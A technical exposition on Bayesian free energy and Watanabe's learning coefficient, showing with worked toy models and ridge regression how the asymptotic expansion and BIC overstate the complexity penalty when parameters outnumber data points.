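# Bayesian free energy when parameters outnumber data points

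## The Bayesian free energy and the learning coefficient

The Bayesian free energy of a statistical model is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, assigns to a dataset. Statisticians use it to compare models, and the model with the lower free energy predicted the data better. In 1978 Gideon Schwarz published a simple large-sample formula for models with a fixed number of well-behaved parameters, in which each parameter adds half the logarithm of the number of data points to the free energy. Neural networks violate the formula's assumptions. Sumio Watanabe found the formula that replaces it, in which the logarithm is multiplied by a number called the learning coefficient instead of half the parameter count. Both results describe a model of fixed size as its data grow without limit. Large neural networks often have more parameters than training examples,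 so it is not at all clear that either formula describes them.

### Evidence and free energy

A model is a family of probability distributions $P(x\mid w)$, one for each setting of a parameter vector $w$ made of $p$ real numbers. The data $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are independent draws from an unknown true distribution $q$. The likelihood of $w$ is the probability $\prod_i P(X_i\mid w)$ that it gives to the data. It is easier to work with the average loss per example,

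$$L_n(w) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log P(X_i\mid w),$$

which in deep learning is the training loss. Its expectation under $q$ is the population loss $L(w)$. A prior density $\varphi(w)$ states how plausible each parameter is before any data arrive, and Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior, a density proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}$. The constant that normalizes the posterior is the evidence, or marginal likelihood, and the free energy is minus its logarithm:

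$$Z_n=\int \varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw,\qquad F_n=-\log Z_n .$$

For example, suppose a coin lands heads seven times in ten flips. A model that fixes the chance of heads at one half gives the observed sequence probability 1/1,024, a free energy of 6.93 in natural logarithms. A model that leaves the chance of heads $w$ free, with a uniform prior, gives it $\int_0^1 w^7(1-w)^3dw = 1/1{,}320$, a free energy of 7.19. The free model includes a better fit than the fair coin, since fixing $w=0.7$ would give a free energy of 6.11. But the evidence averages over all values of $w$, including those that fit badly, and on ten flips this raises the free energy more than the better fit lowers it.

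The free energy is also a running total of prediction errors. By the chain rule of probability, the evidence is a product of factors $P(X_i\mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-1})$, each of which is the posterior's prediction for the next data point given the earlier ones. So $F_n$ is the total log loss of a forecaster who predicts each point in turn and then updates. Let $G_n$ be the generalization loss, the expected log loss of the posterior's prediction on a fresh point after $n$ examples. Then, as Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, records,

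$$\mathbb E[G_n]=\mathbb E[F_{n+1}]-\mathbb E[F_n].$$

This identity is exact and holds for every $n$ and every $p$. The model with the lowest $F_n$ can still differ from the one with the lowest $G_n$, because $F_n$ includes a model's losses on early predictions even if its predictions have since improved.

### Laplace's approximation and BIC

Suppose $L_n$ has a single minimum $\hat w$ in the interior of the parameter space, and that the matrix $J$ of its second derivatives there is positive definite, so that the loss curves upward in every direction. For large $n$ the factor $e^{-nL_n(w)}$ is negligible except very close to $\hat w$. Replacing $L_n$ by its quadratic expansion and the prior by its value at $\hat w$ leaves a Gaussian integral:

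$$Z_n\approx \varphi(\hat w)\,e^{-nL_n(\hat w)}\int e^{-\frac n2 (w-\hat w)^{\top}J(w-\hat w)}\,dw=\varphi(\hat w)\,e^{-nL_n(\hat w)}\Big(\frac{2\pi}{n}\Big)^{p/2}(\det J)^{-1/2}.$$

Taking minus the logarithm gives Laplace's approximation to the free energy,

$$F_n\approx nL_n(\hat w)+\frac p2\log n-\frac p2\log 2\pi+\frac12\log\det J-\log\varphi(\hat w).$$

With $p$ fixed, only the first two terms grow with $n$. Schwarz kept those and dropped the rest, which gives the Bayesian information criterion, $\mathrm{BIC}=nL_n(\hat w)+\frac p2\log n$. Many textbooks multiply it by two. For the coin with a free parameter, BIC is 7.26, close to the exact free energy of 7.19 even with only ten flips.

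*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains the penalty geometrically. The posterior concentrates in a ball of radius about $n^{-1/2}$ around the best parameter. In $p$ dimensions the prior gives such a ball a probability of order $n^{-p/2}$, and minus the logarithm of that is $\frac p2\log n$. The complexity penalty therefore measures how small a share of the prior's probability lies in the region that fits the data. This interpretation still holds when the Gaussian calculation fails.

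### Singular models and the volume law

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere, and singular otherwise. This $p\times p$ matrix measures how quickly the distribution changes as $w$ moves in each direction. If it has a zero eigenvalue, moving $w$ in some direction leaves the distribution unchanged to first order.

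Even the smallest neural network is singular. Take one input $x$, one hidden unit without a nonlinearity, and one output, so that $y=abx+\text{noise}$. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ does not change the network's output, and the determinant of its Fisher matrix is zero at every $(a,b)$. Larger networks have many more directions in which the parameters can change without affecting the output. In Levine's example, a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, so its incoming weights can take any value. Mixture models, hidden Markov models and low-rank regression are singular too. In all of these models $\det J$ can be zero at the optimum, in which case Laplace's formula gives infinite evidence and BIC is no longer justified.

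What replaces the quadratic bowl is a count of how many parameters are nearly optimal. Let $w_0$ be a minimizer of the population loss, let $K(w)=L(w)-L(w_0)$ be the excess loss, and let $v(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability that $K(w)\le\varepsilon$. In a regular model the set where $K\le\varepsilon$ is close to an ellipsoid with axes proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $v(\varepsilon)$ shrinks like $\varepsilon^{p/2}$. Watanabe showed that for any analytic $K$, singular or not,

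$$v(\varepsilon)\sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\big)^{m-1}\qquad(\varepsilon\to0),$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive rational number and $m$ an integer between 1 and $p$. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold, and $m$ is its multiplicity. In a regular model $\lambda=p/2$ and $m=1$. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, describe $\lambda$ as a kind of fractional dimension, and when $m=1$ it has a direct meaning in bits: halving an already small tolerance $\varepsilon$ takes $\lambda$ more bits to specify a good enough parameter.

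The two-weight network shows where the exponent and the logarithm come from. If the true output does not depend on $x$ at all, then with unit noise and an input of mean zero and variance 2 the excess loss is exactly $K(a,b)=a^2b^2$. It vanishes on both axes, which cross at the origin. Put a uniform prior on the square $[-1,1]^2$. By symmetry $v(\varepsilon)$ is the area of the part of the unit square where $ab\le s$, with $s=\sqrt\varepsilon$. For $a$ below $s$ every $b$ qualifies; for larger $a$, only $b\le s/a$ does. Hence

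$$v(\varepsilon)=s+\int_s^1\frac sa\,da=s+s\log\frac1s=\sqrt\varepsilon\,\Big(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\Big),$$

so $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=2$. A regular model with two parameters would have $\lambda=1$.

To get from volume to evidence, ignore sampling noise for a moment and integrate $e^{-nK}$ over the prior. The density of $K$ is the derivative $v'(t)=\log(1/t)/(4\sqrt t)$, and substituting $t=s/n$, with $s$ now the rescaled excess loss, gives

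$$\int_0^1 e^{-nt}\,v'(t)\,dt=\frac{1}{4\sqrt n}\int_0^n e^{-s}s^{-1/2}(\log n-\log s)\,ds\approx\frac{\sqrt\pi}{4}\,\frac{\log n+1.96}{\sqrt n}.$$

Minus the logarithm of this is $\frac12\log n-\log\log n$ plus a constant and a vanishing correction. At $n=1{,}000$ the penalty is 2.09. The regular function $a^2+b^2$ on the same square has a penalty of 7.15, so the singular model has about 160 times the evidence for the same quality of fit. The double logarithm matters at such sample sizes, since $\log\log n$ is 1.93 and $\frac12\log n$ is 3.45.

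Few models can be integrated this directly. The general method uses Heisuke Hironaka's theorem that a suitable change of variables turns any analytic $K$ locally into a product of even powers $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_p^{2k_p}$. The prior, multiplied by the Jacobian determinant of the change of variables, gains the factors $|u_1|^{h_1}\cdots |u_p|^{h_p}$. Then $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$ over all coordinates and all local charts, and $m$ is the largest number of coordinates that reach it in a single chart. *An asymptotic approximation of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models* (2010) uses the same reduction to monomials to obtain the $\lambda\log n$ and $\log\log n$ terms. For $a^2b^2$ no change of variables is needed. Both coordinates have $k=1$ and $h=0$, so both ratios are $\tfrac12$, which gives $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=2$, as in the direct calculation.

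In linear networks with one hidden layer, $\lambda$ can be far below $p/2$. Watanabe tabulates the known values for six inputs, six outputs and a true map of rank 3. With three hidden units the network has 36 weights and $\lambda=13.5$. With six it has 72 weights and $\lambda=17$. Doubling the parameters therefore raises $\lambda$ by 3.5, whereas the regular formula $p/2$ would raise it by 18. Most of the reduction from $p/2=36$ to 17 comes from redundancy, because the six-unit network can express any 6 × 6 matrix, which takes only 36 numbers, and half of that is 18. Only the remaining reduction, from 18 to 17, comes from the true map having lower rank than the network allows, and it depends on the data.

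The same weights can therefore have a different $\lambda$ for a different true distribution. The prior also affects $\lambda$. If the prior is positive at the optimal parameters, $\lambda$ is at most $p/2$. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, is zero at the singularities and makes $\lambda$ at least $p/2$.

### Watanabe's expansion

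For a fixed model, as $n\to\infty$,

$$F_n=nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1),$$

where $O_p(1)$ stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows. The first term is the loss of an optimal parameter on the sample. The next two are the logarithm of the volume law, evaluated at a tolerance of about $1/n$. Sampling noise, which the calculation for $a^2b^2$ left out, changes only the remainder. In a regular model the expansion reduces to BIC up to bounded terms.

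Troiani and Murfet (2026) list the hypotheses in full in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. The parameter set is a compact subset of a space of fixed dimension, the log-likelihood ratio is analytic in $w$, and the prior is smooth and positive. The model must also satisfy a condition called relatively finite variance, which requires the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio between an optimal parameter and $w$ to be at most a constant times $K(w)$. This condition holds automatically when the model contains the true distribution, but it can fail when a singular model does not contain it. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) say in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for networks trained on real data. Their contribution is to apply the volume law in a small ball around one trained network, where they can estimate the exponent by sampling.

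The learning coefficient also sets the rate at which prediction improves. Since $\mathbb E[G_n]$ is the increment of the expected free energy, and $\lambda\log(n+1)-\lambda\log n\approx\lambda/n$, one expects

$$\mathbb E[G_n]=L(w_0)+\frac\lambda n+o\Big(\frac1n\Big).$$

Watanabe proved this by a separate argument, because subtracting two asymptotic expansions leaves remainders that could differ by more than $1/n$. The multiplicity contributes only a term of order $1/(n\log n)$, which is negligible compared with $1/n$. A regular model has an excess loss of $p/(2n)$, and a singular model with the same number of parameters and a positive prior has an excess loss no larger than this.

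These results hold $p$ fixed as $n$ grows. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the $O_p(1)$ term gives no explicit control at a finite sample size, and that the arguments do not carry over directly to models with far more parameters than data. A simple bound shows how large the error can be. Because the logarithm is concave, $F_n$ is at most $n$ times the average training loss under the prior. Suppose a classifier has ten classes, a million parameters and 10,000 training examples, and that networks drawn from the prior have an average loss of 2.3 per example, about the same as uniform guessing. Its free energy is then at most about 23,000, while the BIC penalty alone is 4.6 million. For the singular expansion to satisfy the bound, either $\lambda$ must be below about 2,500 or the $O_p(1)$ remainder must be large enough to cancel most of $\lambda\log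 n$.

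## Where Watanabe's expansion needs a fixed number of parameters

Watanabe's theorem does allow a remainder large enough to cancel most of $\lambda\log n$. Written out with Levine's definition of $O_p(1)$, the theorem reads as follows. For every $p$ and every $\delta>0$ there are numbers $M$ and $N$ such that, for all $n\ge N$,

$$\Pr\Big(\big|F_n-nL_n(w_0)-\lambda\log n+(m-1)\log\log n\big|>M\Big)<\delta .$$

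Both $M$ and $N$ can depend on $p$, and the theorem gives no formula for either. A thousand examples may be plenty for a model with ten parameters but far too few for one with ten thousand. If $p$ grows slowly enough with $n$, then $n$ stays above $N$ and the expansion still holds, but the theorem does not specify how slow that growth must be. Troiani and Murfet prove a related bound on code length, whose additive constant depends on the description of the model but not on $n$ or the data. A wider network has a different description, so its constant can differ.

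### A model with an exact free energy

Take the excess loss $K(w)=\tfrac12|w|^2$ and give each of the $p$ coordinates an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $1/p$. With this variance the average loss under the prior is $\tfrac12$ for every $p$. The model is regular, so $\lambda=p/2$ and $m=1$. Leave out sampling noise for the moment. The integral splits into $p$ identical factors, and the free energy is exactly

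$$F=-\log\prod_{j=1}^p\sqrt{\frac{p}{2\pi}}\int e^{-(n+p)w_j^2/2}\,dw_j=\frac p2\log\Big(1+\frac np\Big).$$

For $p=10{,}000$ and $n=1{,}000$ this is 477 nats (units of natural logarithm), while $\lambda\log n$ is 34,539. To see where the difference comes from, rewrite the formula as

$$\frac p2\log\Big(1+\frac np\Big)=\frac p2\log n-\frac p2\log p+\frac p2\log\Big(1+\frac pn\Big),$$

which in numbers is $477=34{,}539-46{,}052+11{,}990$. At fixed $p$ the second term is a constant and the third vanishes as $n$ grows, so both belong to the remainder. The term $-\frac p2\log p$ comes from the prior density at the best parameter, which Laplace's formula includes and Schwarz dropped.

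Even with the constant restored, the expansion fails at this sample size. It gives a free energy of $\frac p2\log(n/p)=-11{,}513$, which is impossible because without noise the evidence cannot exceed 1, so the free energy cannot be negative. The third term drops below one nat only when $n$ exceeds about $p^2/2$, or 50 million. Without the constant, as in BIC, $F$ reaches 90% of $\lambda\log n$ only at about $n=p^{10}=10^{40}$.

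This example involves no singularities. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) argue in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that BIC wrongly rejects deep networks because Laplace's approximation is invalid for singular models, and that the correct penalty $\lambda\log n$ may be much smaller. Here Laplace's approximation is valid for large $n$ and $\lambda$ is exactly $p/2$, yet the penalty is still 72 times too large. So a free energy far below BIC is not, on its own, evidence of singular geometry.

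The scale of the prior matters. With variance 1 per coordinate, the free energy would be $\frac p2\log(1+n)=34{,}544$, and $\lambda\log n$ would be within 5 nats of it. But the average loss under that prior is $p/2$, or 5,000 nats per example, and it rises with every added parameter. Standard initializations of neural networks shrink the weights as the width grows to avoid this kind of growth in the loss, so the $1/p$ scaling is more relevant.

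The formula also holds with noise. Let each $X_i$ be a $p$-dimensional Gaussian vector with identity covariance and mean $w_0$, where $w_0$ is drawn from the prior. The average of $F_n-nL_n(w_0)$ is then exactly $\frac p2\log(1+n/p)$. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (Rao, 2026) derives the closed-form evidence for linear models with Gaussian noise, which gives the same result. Stacking the $n$ vectors gives $np$ scalar observations, half the log-determinant in Rao's formula equals $\frac p2\log(1+n/p)$, and the quadratic terms cancel on average. Ordinary regression has one number per example and a random design, which changes the determinant.

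### Resolution on a compact parameter set

The proof begins with the change of variables that turns $K$ into a product of even powers. Watanabe uses the compactness of the parameter set to get finitely many coordinate charts, each of which can be taken to be the cube $[0,1]^p$. The evidence is then a finite sum of integrals over cubes. Hironaka's theorem applies to one function at a time. Adding a hidden unit produces a new function on a larger space, with its own charts and its own $\lambda$ and $m$. The theorem does not bound how fast the number of charts grows as units are added.

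In a regular model Watanabe needs $p$ charts. The $i$-th chart sets $w_i=u_i$ and $w_j=u_iu_j$ for every other $j$. In the toy model this gives

$$K=\tfrac12u_i^2\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne i}u_j^2\Big),$$

with Jacobian $|u_i|^{p-1}$. So $k=1$ and $h=p-1$, and the ratio $(h+1)/(2k)$ is $p/2$, as it should be. The proof then cuts each chart into $2^p$ cubes according to the signs of the coordinates. For fixed $p$ that is harmless bookkeeping. But a sum of $2^p$ equal terms exceeds a single term by $p\log2$ in logarithm, which is 6,931 nats when $p=10{,}000$, so a bound on each cube separately says little about the total.

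### The Gaussian limit of the noise

Sampling noise enters through a random function $\xi_n$, defined by

$$L_n(w)-L_n(w_0)=K(w)-\sqrt{\frac{K(w)}n}\;\xi_n(w).$$

The relatively finite variance condition and the change of variables make $\xi_n$ well defined even where $K=0$. Watanabe then applies a central limit theorem for functions. As $n$ grows, $\xi_n$ converges uniformly to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian, and the expected square of its maximum stays finite. This result is for one fixed $p$-dimensional space, and in a larger space the maximum is taken over more directions.

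The Gaussian vectors above, now with $w_0=0$, show how fast it grows. In the direction of a unit vector $v$, the noise is $\xi_n=\sqrt2\,v\cdot g$, where $g$ is a vector of $p$ independent standard normal variables. Its maximum over all directions is $\sqrt2\,|g|$, or about $\sqrt{2p}=141$. For these data $\xi_n$ is exactly Gaussian at every $n$, so the only problem is its size. With other data, the normal approximation may hold only if $n$ grows faster than $p$.

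The effect on the free energy is explicit:

$$F_n-nL_n(w_0)=\frac p2\log\Big(1+\frac np\Big)-\frac{n}{n+p}\cdot\frac{\chi^2_p}{2},$$

where $\chi^2_p$ is a sum of $p$ squared standard normal numbers. As $n\to\infty$ the last term tends to $-\frac12\chi^2_p$, which Levine gives as the random part of the remainder in any regular model. It averages $-p/2$, here $-5{,}000$ nats, with a standard deviation of only 71. At $n=1{,}000$ it averages $-455$ and leaves 22 of the original 477 nats. The cancellation is this strong because the prior happens to be centered on the true parameter.

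The first term of the expansion has a similar problem, because one usually knows the lowest training loss $L_n(\hat w)$ but not $L_n(w_0)$. Watanabe notes that the difference $nL_n(w_0)-nL_n(\hat w)$ averages about $p/2$ in a regular model that contains the truth. It is much larger in a singular model, where it depends on the maximum of the Gaussian process. If $p$ is fixed, the difference stays of constant order as $n$ grows. With $p=10{,}000$ and $n=1{,}000$, the average for a regular model is already about five nats per example.

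### The leading pole

The exponent $\lambda$ enters the proof through the zeta function

$$\zeta(z)=\int K(w)^z\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

This integral extends to a function of a complex variable with poles on the negative real axis. The largest pole is at $-\lambda$ and has order $m$. A simple pole at $-\mu$ adds a term of order $n^{-\mu}$ to the evidence, so for fixed $p$ the term from the pole at $-\lambda$ dominates when $n$ is large enough.

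In the toy model $\zeta(z)=p^{-z}\,\Gamma(\tfrac p2+z)/\Gamma(\tfrac p2)$, with simple poles at $-\frac p2,-\frac p2-1,-\frac p2-2$ and so on. Their contributions are the terms of a binomial series:

$$\Big(1+\frac np\Big)^{-p/2}=\Big(\frac pn\Big)^{p/2}\Big[1-\frac{p^2}{2n}+\frac{p^3(p+2)}{8n^2}-\cdots\Big].$$

For $p=10{,}000$ and $n=1{,}000$, the second term is 50,000 times the first and has the opposite sign. The series diverges whenever $n<p$, so keeping only the leading pole does not give even a rough approximation to the evidence.

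Singular models can need even larger samples. Consider a chain of $p$ linear layers with one unit each, $y=w_1w_2\cdots w_p\,x+\text{noise}$, with a uniform prior on $[-1,1]^p$ and a true output that does not depend on $x$. This is a deeper version of the previous section's two-weight network. With the same noise and input variance, $K=w_1^2\cdots w_p^2$, so $\lambda=\frac12$ and $m=p$. Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020), in *Evidence bounds in singular models*, observe that for such products $-\log K$ is a sum of independent exponential variables under the prior, one per coordinate. Here each has mean 2, so $-\log K$ is typically about $2p$, and the asymptotic form needs $\log n$ to be much larger than $2p$.

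With ten layers and $n=1{,}000$, the expansion without its constant term gives $\frac12\log n-9\log\log n=-13.9$. The actual free energy without noise is about 0.01, because nearly every network drawn from the prior has an excess loss far below $1/1{,}000$. Even reaching $\log n=2p=20$ would take 485 million examples.

### What the constant contains

Bhattacharya and colleagues replace the limit with upper and lower bounds on the noise-free evidence, both of the form $C(\log n)^{m-1}/n^{\lambda}$. The constants do not depend on $n$, but they may depend on the dimension. For the chain of layers, the constant in the limit is $2^{-p}\sqrt\pi/(p-1)!$, which adds 19.2 nats to the free energy at $p=10$ and grows in contribution like $p\log p$.

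The same kind of constant appears in the geometric argument for $\lambda$. When $K$ is a sum $c_1w_1^2+\dots+c_{d}w_{d}^2$ over the $d$ directions that affect it, Murfet and colleagues give the volume where $K<t$ as $t^{d/2}/\sqrt{c_1\cdots c_{d}}$ times a constant that depends only on $d$. That constant includes the volume of the unit ball in $d$ dimensions, whose logarithm is about $-31{,}900$ for $d=10{,}000$. One can drop the constant when finding the exponent for a single network, but has to keep it when comparing networks of different widths.

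### A coefficient at the actual sample size

Since the limit is the problem, one can measure the slope of the free energy before taking it. Define the scale-dependent learning coefficient $\lambda(n)$ as the derivative of the complexity part of the free energy with respect to $\log n$. In the toy model,

$$\lambda(n)=\frac{d}{d\log n}\,\frac p2\log\Big(1+\frac np\Big)=\frac p2\cdot\frac{n}{n+p},$$

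which is 455 in the running example, against $\lambda=5{,}000$. Without noise, $\lambda(n)$ is also $n$ times the average excess loss under the posterior. The posterior precision (inverse variance) of each coordinate is $n+p$, of which $n$ comes from the data and $p$ from the prior, so each coordinate contributes one half times the share due to the data.

Integrating the slope $\lambda(t)$ against $dt/t$ gives the free energy, $F=\int_0^n\lambda(t)\,dt/t$. The integral would equal $\lambda\log n$ if the slope had been at its final value since the first example. In the toy model, the slope is close to $p/2$ only once $n$ is well above $p$, and is much smaller before then. The slope approaches $p/2$ sooner than the total approaches $(p/2)\log n$, because differentiation removes the constant offset left by the earlier data. The slope reaches 90% of $p/2$ at $n=9p$, or 90,000 examples.

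Rao proposes a similar slope as an estimator of $\lambda$, fitting the logarithm of the evidence against $\log n$ in regressions with six parameters. The fit term $nL_n(w_0)$ must be subtracted first, because it grows in proportion to $n$. The slope also should not be halved, as it is in Rao's formula, because that would give $\lambda/2$ under Rao's own expansion. Furman and Lau instead estimated $\lambda$ by sampling, and recovered the theoretical values in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. They could not make the same comparison for deep nonlinear networks, because nobody had calculated $\lambda$ for one.

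### Four regimes

In the toy model, sending $n$ to infinity first makes the ratio of $F$ to $\lambda\log n$ tend to 1, and sending $p$ to infinity first makes it tend to 0. At a fixed $n=1{,}000$ the two quantities separate quickly as parameters are added:

| $p$ | $\lambda\log n$ | Exact $F$ | $\lambda$ | $\lambda(n)$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 34.5 | 23.1 | 5 | 4.95 |
| 100 | 345 | 120 | 50 | 45.5 |
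| 1,000 | 3,454 | 347 | 500 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 34,539 | 477 | 5,000 | 455 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.45 million | 499.8 | 500,000 | 499.5 |

**Fixed $p$.** This is the setting of Watanabe's theorem. The free energy is $\frac p2\log n$ plus a constant, and $\lambda(n)$ tends to $p/2$.

**$p$ growing more slowly than $n$.** The free energy is close to $\frac p2\log(n/p)$, so the number of examples per parameter replaces $n$ inside the logarithm. If $p=\sqrt n$, this is half of $\lambda\log n$. Without noise, the posterior's mean squared distance from the best parameter is $p/(n+p)$, so the posterior concentrates around that parameter exactly when $p/n\to0$.

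If $p$ grows in proportion to $n$, the number of samples per parameter, $\alpha=n/p$, stays fixed. The free energy is then $\frac p2\log(1+\alpha)$, which is proportional to $p$ and has no $\log n$ term, and $\lambda(n)$ is $\frac p2\cdot\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$. *Information bottleneck theory of high-dimensional regression* (2022) takes a limit of this type, in which the sample size and input dimension go to infinity at a fixed ratio. *Exact results on high-dimensional linear regression via statistical physics* (2020) does the same and calculates the free energy per data point. The input dimension equals the number of parameters in linear regression, but not in a network. If the input dimension and width of a two-layer network both grow in proportion to $n$, the number of weights grows like $n^2$.

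When $p$ is far above $n$, both $F$ and $\lambda(n)$ approach $n/2$, so they depend on the number of examples and not on the number of parameters. This limit is $n$ times the average loss under the prior, the upper bound that the previous section derived from the concavity of the logarithm. The toy model learns almost nothing in this regime because the data are spread evenly over too many directions. A quadratic model with the same prior in every direction can still learn here if its loss depends much more strongly on some directions than on others.

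## The exact evidence of ridge regression with many features

In the quadratic toy model, every example measured all $p$ parameters with noise. In linear regression, each example gives only one number, and the random inputs determine which combinations of parameters the data constrain. The evidence still has a closed form at every $n$ and $p$, so one can compare the asymptotic expansion with the exact answer on finite random data.

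### Integrating out the weights

Let $X$ be an $n\times p$ matrix with one input per row and independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. The labels are $y=Xw+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with known variance $\sigma^2$. Each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $s\sigma^2/p$. The squared length of an input is about $p$, so the signal $x^\top w$ has prior variance $s\sigma^2$ for any number of features, and $s$ is the signal-to-noise ratio. The number of features and the number of parameters are both $p$.

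Averaged over the prior, $y$ is a sum of Gaussian vectors. It is therefore Gaussian itself, with mean 0 and covariance $\sigma^2V$, where $V=I+\frac sp XX^\top$. Minus the logarithm of its density is the free energy:

$$F_n=\frac n2\log(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,y^\top V^{-1}y+\frac12\log\det V .$$

The middle term measures fit. It equals the minimum over $w$ of $\big(|y-Xw|^2+\frac ps|w|^2\big)/2\sigma^2$, the objective of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights. The ridge penalty is $p/s$, so it is stronger when the assumed signal is weaker.

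For a given $X$, if the labels come from this model, $y^\top V^{-1}y$ and $|\varepsilon|^2$ both average $n\sigma^2$. The average of $F_n-nL_n(w_0)$ is then exactly $\frac12\log\det V$, the complexity term to compare with $\lambda\log n$.

The population excess loss is $|w-w_0|^2/2\sigma^2$, so the model is regular and its learning coefficient is $\lambda=p/2$ at every $n$. *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2023) calls the case of more parameters than data singular, because the second-derivative matrix of the training loss then has no inverse. But the learning coefficient depends on the population loss, which here curves upward in every direction. The training loss has flat directions only because there are too few examples, and enough data would remove them.

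### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Engineers use the same log-determinant to calculate how much information a radio link with many antennas can carry. In that setting, Akrout and Heath (2026) note in *A Finite-SNR Closed Form for the Full-CSI Capacity* that multiplying a matrix by its transpose gives the same nonzero eigenvalues in either order, at most $\min(n,p)$ of them. If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the eigenvalues of $XX^\top/p$, the complexity term is $\frac12\sum_i\log(1+sx_i)$.

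When $n$ and the number of features $p$ go to infinity with $\alpha=n/p$ fixed, the histogram of these eigenvalues settles on a fixed curve, the Marchenko–Pastur law. Its density is

$$f_\alpha(x)=\frac{\sqrt{(x-a)(b-x)}}{2\pi\alpha x},\qquad a=(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2,\quad b=(1+\sqrt\alpha)^2,$$

between $a$ and $b$. If $\alpha>1$ there is also a point mass of $1-1/\alpha$ at zero, because only $p$ of the $n$ eigenvalues can be nonzero. For $p=10{,}000$ and $n=1{,}000$ the eigenvalues lie between about 0.47 and 1.73. The complexity term per example tends to half the average of $\log(1+sx)$ over this law.

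Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2022), in *Monotonicity and Double Descent in Uncertainty Estimation with Gaussian Processes*, calculate that average by integrating the trace of an inverse matrix. One can also get it by adding examples one at a time. Let $v\sigma^2$ be the variance that the posterior still assigns to the signal at a fresh input. The next label has predictive variance $(1+v)\sigma^2$, so it adds $\frac12\log(1+v)$ to the complexity term. In high dimensions $v$ is nearly the same for every fresh input:

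$$v=\frac sp\,\mathrm{tr}\Big(I+\frac sp X^\top X\Big)^{-1}.$$

At an input already in the training set, its own label has reduced the variance from about $v$ to $v/(1+v)$. Summing $v/(1+v)$ over the $n$ training inputs gives the trace of $\frac sp X^\top X\,(I+\frac sp X^\top X)^{-1}$, which is $p(1-v/s)$ by the definition of $v$. Hence

$$v=s\Big(1-\alpha\,\frac{v}{1+v}\Big),\qquad\text{or}\qquad v^2+(1-s+\alpha s)\,v-s=0 .$$

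Taking the positive root and adding up the contributions of all $n$ examples gives

$$\frac12\log\det V\approx\frac p2\log\frac sv+\frac n2\Big[\log(1+v)-\frac{v}{1+v}\Big].$$

The approximation is very accurate at moderate sizes. *A New Approach for Capacity Analysis of Large Dimensional Multi-Antenna Channels* shows that, for complex Gaussian entries, the mean of the log-determinant differs from its limiting formula by a term of order $1/n$, and the log-determinant's fluctuations stay of order one as the matrix grows.

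### Both ends of the formula

With many examples per parameter, $v$ is close to $p/n$, and the complexity term becomes

$$\frac p2\log n+\frac p2\log\frac sp+\frac{p^2}{2sn}-\frac{p^2}{4n}+\cdots$$

The first term is Watanabe's $\lambda\log n$. When $s=1$, the second term changes $\log n$ to $\log(n/p)$, as in the toy model. The remaining terms vanish as $n$ grows with $p$ fixed, but for $p=10{,}000$ and $s=1$ they fall below one nat only when $n$ exceeds about 25 million.

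When there are far fewer examples than parameters, only $n$ eigenvalues of $X^\top X/p$ are nonzero, and all of them are close to 1. The complexity term is then about $\frac n2\log(1+s)$, which is linear in $n$ and does not depend on $p$.

For $p=10{,}000$, $n=1{,}000$ and $s=1$, the quadratic equation gives $v=0.951$, and the complexity term is 340 nats. BIC's penalty, which here equals $\lambda\log n$, is 34,539 nats, about a hundred times too large. Replacing $p$ by the number of nonzero eigenvalues still gives too large a penalty, $\frac n2\log n = 3{,}454$ nats, because the logarithm itself is wrong at this sample size. In the fixed-$p$ limit, each eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ grows like $n$, which produces the $\log n$. When $p$ is well above $n$, a new example mostly adds a new nonzero eigenvalue instead of enlarging the old ones.

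The 340 nats is an average over datasets. For a single dataset, $F_n-nL_n(w_0)$ has a standard deviation of about 22 nats, so chance variation cannot explain a gap of 34,000 nats.

The result also does not depend much on whether the weights came from the prior. In *Misspecification Analysis of High-Dimensional Random Effects Models*, Hu and Li (2022) study the same Gaussian evidence when the true weight vector is fixed and the noise need not be Gaussian. They prove that, with independent, symmetric inputs, maximizing the evidence recovers the true signal-to-noise ratio as $n$ and $p$ grow at a fixed ratio, including when $p$ exceeds $n$. The random inputs have no preferred direction, so to leading order only the length of the weight vector matters.

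### Effective degrees of freedom

The eigenvalues also give a count of how many directions the data determine. The effective degrees of freedom are

$$\mathrm{df}=\sum_i\frac{s x_i}{1+s x_i}=\frac{nv}{1+v}=p\Big(1-\frac vs\Big),$$

where the last two expressions hold in the large-size limit. A direction with $sx_i$ far above 1 counts as almost one, and a direction with $sx_i$ far below 1 counts as almost zero. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) takes this definition from David MacKay and interprets it as the number of parameters that the data have determined. The count can never exceed the smaller of $n$ and $p$, as *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) points out for models with one output.

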